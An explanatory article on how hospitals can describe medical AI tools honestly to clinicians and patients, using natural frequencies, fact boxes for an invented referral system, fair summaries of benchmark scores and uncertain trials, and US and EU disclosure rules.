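Participants found the usual warnings too vague, and several experts admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations matter. The experts thought it safest for the software to block its use for patients outside the intended group, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, since a patient in their sixties can be frailer than one of 72. Many clinicians also expected colleagues to ignore pop-up warnings.

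Finally, they wanted the information inside the software they already use, with a short summary first and details for those who want them.

Sixteen participants are too few to represent a profession. All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialised hospitals, 18 of the 26 invited didn't take part, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. The study didn't include patients, nurses or family doctors. But an earlier study with a different method found similar needs. In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limitations, and what its makers had designed it to do well. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

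But a hospital shouldn't just supply whatever clinicians request. The Dutch clinicians wanted to know the size of the training data as a sign of reliability, but Epic developed its first sepsis model using 405,000 patient encounters, and the model still ranked patients poorly at the University of Michigan. Some participants also suggested P values because doctors are used to them, but a P value doesn't show how many patients a system helps.

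### Existing formats

Google introduced Model Cards, one- or two-page summaries of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. A team at Duke University reworked the idea for clinicians as Model Facts, which adds advice on when to use a model's output and when not to. The team also drew on drug fact boxes, which show patients a medicine's benefits and harms. TRIPOD+AI, by contrast, is a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a study of a prediction model.

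| Format | Intended readers | Main content | Evidence on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Card | Mostly developers | Training data, intended use, performance | The format that Mingels and colleagues' participants liked least |
| Model Facts | Clinicians | Uses, misuses, warnings, a table of performance | First page liked most, but readers in another study didn't understand the performance table |
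| TRIPOD+AI | Readers of research papers | Patients included and excluded, methods, results | Familiar layout, but partly too technical |
| Drug fact box | Patients | Outcomes with and without a medicine | Better understanding in randomised trials, described below |

Participants in the Dutch study found no format sufficient. Model Facts was short and practical, but its example didn't give the number of training patients or the rules for including them. The TRIPOD+AI example gave more of this information, though some clinicians said they might as well read the whole paper. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected the ranking. More importantly, the interviews recorded what people liked, and people can like a page they misunderstand. The finding about the performance table that Mingels and colleagues cite from Frey and colleagues is therefore more worrying than any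 of the complaints.

Newer labels are meant for patients too. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for mental health tools, developed within a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. It has eight sections, including warnings, clinical evidence and privacy. The main layer is meant to be readable by an 11- or 12-year-old, with technical details for clinicians kept separately. The label covers useful points that other formats tend to omit, such as whether the tool is suitable in a crisis. But its performance field covers only how the model performed "across studies", so a developer could fill it in with just "90% accurate".

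Nobody has yet tested whether readers understand the label. Moon and colleagues cite research in which similar information increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Increasing trust is the wrong goal for a hospital, because a good label should make people trust a bad product less.

### Experiments on explaining risk

Research on explaining medical numbers has found that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of people that start from a whole group, than with percentages. The invented system in the clinic with 2% prevalence flags 90% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who don't. Most people can't work out from these percentages how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. In natural frequencies, 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the system flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Readers then only have to add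 18 and 98 to see that 18 of the 116 flagged patients are ill.

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four problems of this kind, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. The physicians got 10% right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), which pooled 226 results from physicians and other people, found averages of 4% and 24%. Counts help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong, so a hospital should print the answer as well as the counts.

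Other research compares presenting risks in absolute and relative terms. Suppose doctors in this clinic miss 8 of the 20 patients with the condition and the system misses 2. A seller can truthfully say that the system "cuts missed cases by 75%", or that it finds six more patients in every 1,000. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011), a Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, found that people who saw the relative figure judged a benefit to be larger and were more easily persuaded by it, but didn't understand it any better.

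Mixing relative and absolute figures is even worse. The claim "Cuts missed cases by 75%, with extra appointments for only 7% of healthy patients" uses a relative figure for the benefit and an absolute one for the harm. If the benefit is given in absolute terms and the harm in relative terms, the same system finds the condition in an extra 0.6% of patients and multiplies needless appointments by 3.5.

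Fact boxes put the benefits and harms side by side in absolute numbers. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested them in two randomised trials with American adults, published as *Using a drug facts box to communicate drug benefits and harms*. One group saw drug advertisements with the usual small print, and the other saw the same advertisements with a fact box instead. In the trial of heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those without it. In the trial of drugs to prevent heart disease, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

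None of these experiments tested information about an AI system. The results on natural frequencies probably carry over, since a flag is a test result and the arithmetic is identical. The fact box results are harder to transfer, because a drug box usually reports patient outcomes from a randomised trial, and most AI systems haven't been tested in one. But a hospital can easily test its own box by showing a draft to ten clinicians and ten patients and asking how many flagged people have the condition, how many sick people the system misses, and what to do if someone without a flag gets worse. If several people get the same question wrong, the hospital should rewrite the line that answers it.

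### Writing the explanation

The explanation should start with the decision the tool supports and the patients it is for, because every number that follows depends on them. Mingels and colleagues mention INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. In one study, people used it to guide the choice of first treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate. An explanation that began "for patients who have completed treatment" would at least have made the mistake obvious.

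Next come the counts per 1,000 patients, with the system and with a named comparator, each with a range.

The reader should also be able to distinguish what the hospital measured from what it calculated. If a claim such as "the system will save three lives a year" was calculated, the hospital should say so.

Limits are most useful when they describe a situation that staff will recognise. For example, a nurse can tell when "not tested in children" applies, but not when "use with caution in atypical populations" does. Some limits come from the hospital rather than the software, such as a specialist clinic that has no room for more patients.

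### A fact box for the invented system

Suppose the clinic with 2% prevalence ran the invented system silently on 6,950 patients, 139 of whom had the condition. The system flagged 125 of the 139 and 681 of the patients without the condition. The clinic's doctors, who couldn't see the flags, referred 83 of the 139 and 195 of the others. Among the 139, the system flagged 50 whom the doctors didn't refer, and the doctors referred 8 whom the system didn't flag. Among the patients without the condition, 45 were both flagged and referred. Suppose also that the clinic has since added enough specialist appointments for everyone the system flags. The version for clinicians could look like this, with the real name of the condition filled in.

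| Facts for clinicians: per 1,000 patients | Doctors decide whom to refer | Staff refer everyone the system flags | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition who are referred | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 more (4 to 8) |
| Patients with the condition who are missed | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 6 fewer (4 to 8) |
| Patients without the condition who are referred | 28 of 980 | 98 of 980 | 70 more (62 to 78) |
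| Specialist appointments | 40 | 116 | 76 more |

| Facts for clinicians | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to book a specialist appointment |
| Patients | Adults attending this clinic, about 2% of whom have the condition |
| If the system flags a patient | About 16 in 100 flagged patients have the condition. A flag is not a diagnosis. |
| If it doesn't | About 2 in 884 unflagged patients have the condition. Refer anyone who worries you. |
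| The trade-off | About 12 extra needless appointments for each extra patient found |
| What we measured | Flags from version 3.1 and doctors' referrals, in the same 6,950 patients of this clinic, January 2025 to June 2026 |
| What we assumed | Staff refer exactly the patients flagged, every patient attends, and the specialist always makes the right diagnosis |
| What we don't know | Whether patients live longer or feel better. Whether the system works as well for minority patients, as only 14 of those tested had the condition. |
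| Do not use it | To start treatment or choose a risky procedure. For children or pregnant women, whom we didn't test. When there are fewer than 78 appointments per 1,000 patients, because the system would then find no more cases than doctors do. |
| Problems and questions | Name and phone number of the responsible clinician. Next review: January 2027, or before any software update. |

A seller would be most likely to leave out the trade-off row. The doctors already find 12 cases with 28 needless appointments. Switching to the system would find six more cases but add 70 needless appointments, or nearly 12 for each additional case. The system's overall average is lower, at about five per case, because 18 of the 116 patients it flags have the condition. A clinic should switch if it would accept 19 needless appointments for each additional case, but it is better off with its doctors' referrals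 if it would accept only nine.

Patients need fewer numbers and more about what will happen to them.

| Facts for patients | |
|---|---|
| What is this? | A computer program checks your results. It tells our staff if you may need to see a specialist. |
| How well does it work? | Out of 1,000 people at this clinic, 20 have the condition. The program finds 18 of them and misses 2. The number it misses could be anywhere from 1 to 3. It also flags 98 people who do not have the condition. |
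| Is it better than doctors alone? | Doctors here found 12 of the 20 people. They also sent 28 people to a specialist who did not have the condition. |
| What if it flags me? | We will offer you a visit to a specialist. Most people with a flag are fine. Out of 100 people with a flag, about 16 have the condition and 84 do not. |
| What if it does not flag me? | You probably do not have the condition, but the program can be wrong. Out of 884 people without a flag, 2 have it. Call us if you feel worse or do not get better. |
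| What do we not know? | We do not know if the program helps people live longer or feel better. We did not test it on children or pregnant women. |
| What can I choose? | You can say no to the visit. You can also ask a doctor to decide without the program. |
| Who can I ask? | Name and phone number |

The last choice has to be real. If the clinic can't offer a decision without the system, it should remove that line.

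The claim "90% accurate" can then be replaced everywhere it appears.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Seller's claim | "90% accurate" |
| For clinicians | "In a clinic where 2% of patients have the condition, the system flags 18 of every 20 patients who have it and 98 of every 980 who don't. Our doctors refer 12 and 28." |
| For patients | "Out of 20 people with the condition, the program finds 18. Most people it flags do not have the condition." |

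Managers may want a third version of the explanation. A researcher interviewed by Goerss and colleagues would describe a system to a commercial director by the time it saves and the extra patients the hospital could treat. This system instead requires 76 more specialist appointments per 1,000 patients. Any saving would have to come from earlier diagnosis, which the clinic hasn't measured.

### Explaining a benchmark score

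For an assistant built on a language model, the only published figure may be its score on a fixed set of test questions. An explanation of the score should say what the questions were, how other models or people did on the same test, and which version the developer tested and when. "GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional" gives a reader almost none of this. A better version would be:

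"On 525 test cases based on clinicians' questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 in September 2026, after a deduction for long answers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5. The score is not the percentage of correct answers. It also doesn't show how many answers were unsafe, how well the model works with our records, or whether patients do better."

If doctors took the same test as the model, the explanation should also give their score and the conditions they worked under. If they didn't, it shouldn't describe the model as "as good as a doctor". Patients rarely need the score. It is more useful for them to know that an AI assistant drafted their letter, that a named clinician checked it, and whom to call if something looks wrong.

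### Explaining an uncertain result

Many good studies end without a clear answer, and summaries tend to turn these into either a success or a failure. After the Kenyan trial, "AI Consult cut treatment failures by 23%" would ignore how uncertain the estimate was, and "AI Consult had no effect" would be just as wrong. A fair summary would be:

"For every 1,000 patients, there may have been about five fewer treatment failures with AI Consult. The true effect could be anything from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool helps."

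The width of the range matters more than whether it includes zero. Suppose a much larger trial of another tool found a range from one fewer failure per 1,000 patients to one more. If the hospital had decided beforehand that a difference of fewer than two wouldn't matter, it could fairly say the tool made no important difference. It couldn't say this about AI Consult, because the range for that tool includes 13 fewer failures, which would matter a great deal.

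When a trial is designed to show that a system isn't worse, the summary should state the margin, which is how much worse a result the researchers had agreed to accept. For the Swedish mammography trial, instead of "AI-supported reading was no worse," the summary could say, "There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI could be up to 35% lower or 18% higher than without it, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%."

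"No evidence of harm" is ambiguous because readers can't tell whether researchers looked for harm and found little or never looked. The hospital should say which and, if researchers did look, how many cases they checked and how high the true rate of harm could still be. It can tell patients "we don't know yet," which is short and accurate.

### What US developers have to disclose

A hospital can write most of a fact box from its own tests, but only the developer knows which patients' data the model was trained on. In the United States, the rule that requires many developers to share this information is about to end.

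The rule applied through the federal certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, as part of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

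In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes both duties. Its main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to GAO's official review of the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had originally proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, by the count in Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but the final rule removes 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). The final rule still removes the AI disclosures, although a large majority of the public comments opposed this.

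ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that complying with the rule discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is believable, given how little time the Dutch clinicians said they had. But as some commenters pointed out, the disclosures were at least as useful to the committees that choose and monitor these tools. If clinicians rarely open the disclosures, they should get a better summary, but the committees should still receive the facts.

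The FDA is only a partial substitute. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside its device review. Even for the products it reviews, the public may learn little. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, which found that only 7 of 161 recently cleared AI devices disclosed the racial make-up of their training data. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (Farah, Murris and colleagues, 2023) records that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agree that users should get clear information, including a model's performance in appropriate subgroups. But this guiding principle doesn't bind developers.

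American hospitals that use such tools should save the 31 attributes before 28 December, while developers still have to supply them. Nonalgorithmic advises that, after that date, hospitals write the attributes into purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small one may not have the bargaining power, which is the best argument for the federal rule.

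Knowing who pays for a tool, and how, can be as important as knowing how it works. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. The companies earn part of their income from savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to get them.

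### What EU developers have to disclose

Disclosure duties in the EU are increasing slowly. In addition to the performance figures required under the AI Act's accuracy duty, Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give clear instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, how to interpret its output, and the human oversight and maintenance it needs. For AI in medical devices, this duty is also postponed to August 2028.

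Until then, hospitals can rely on the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires instructions that state a device's purpose, intended patients, performance and remaining risks. It doesn't require counts per 1,000 patients or a comparison with usual care, so a manufacturer can comply while still describing a device as "90% accurate". The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most AI software.

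Both sets of instructions are mainly for the hospital or clinician who uses the system. A patient whose scan goes through the software may never see them, so the hospital's own fact box may be the only account of the software's performance that the patient gets.
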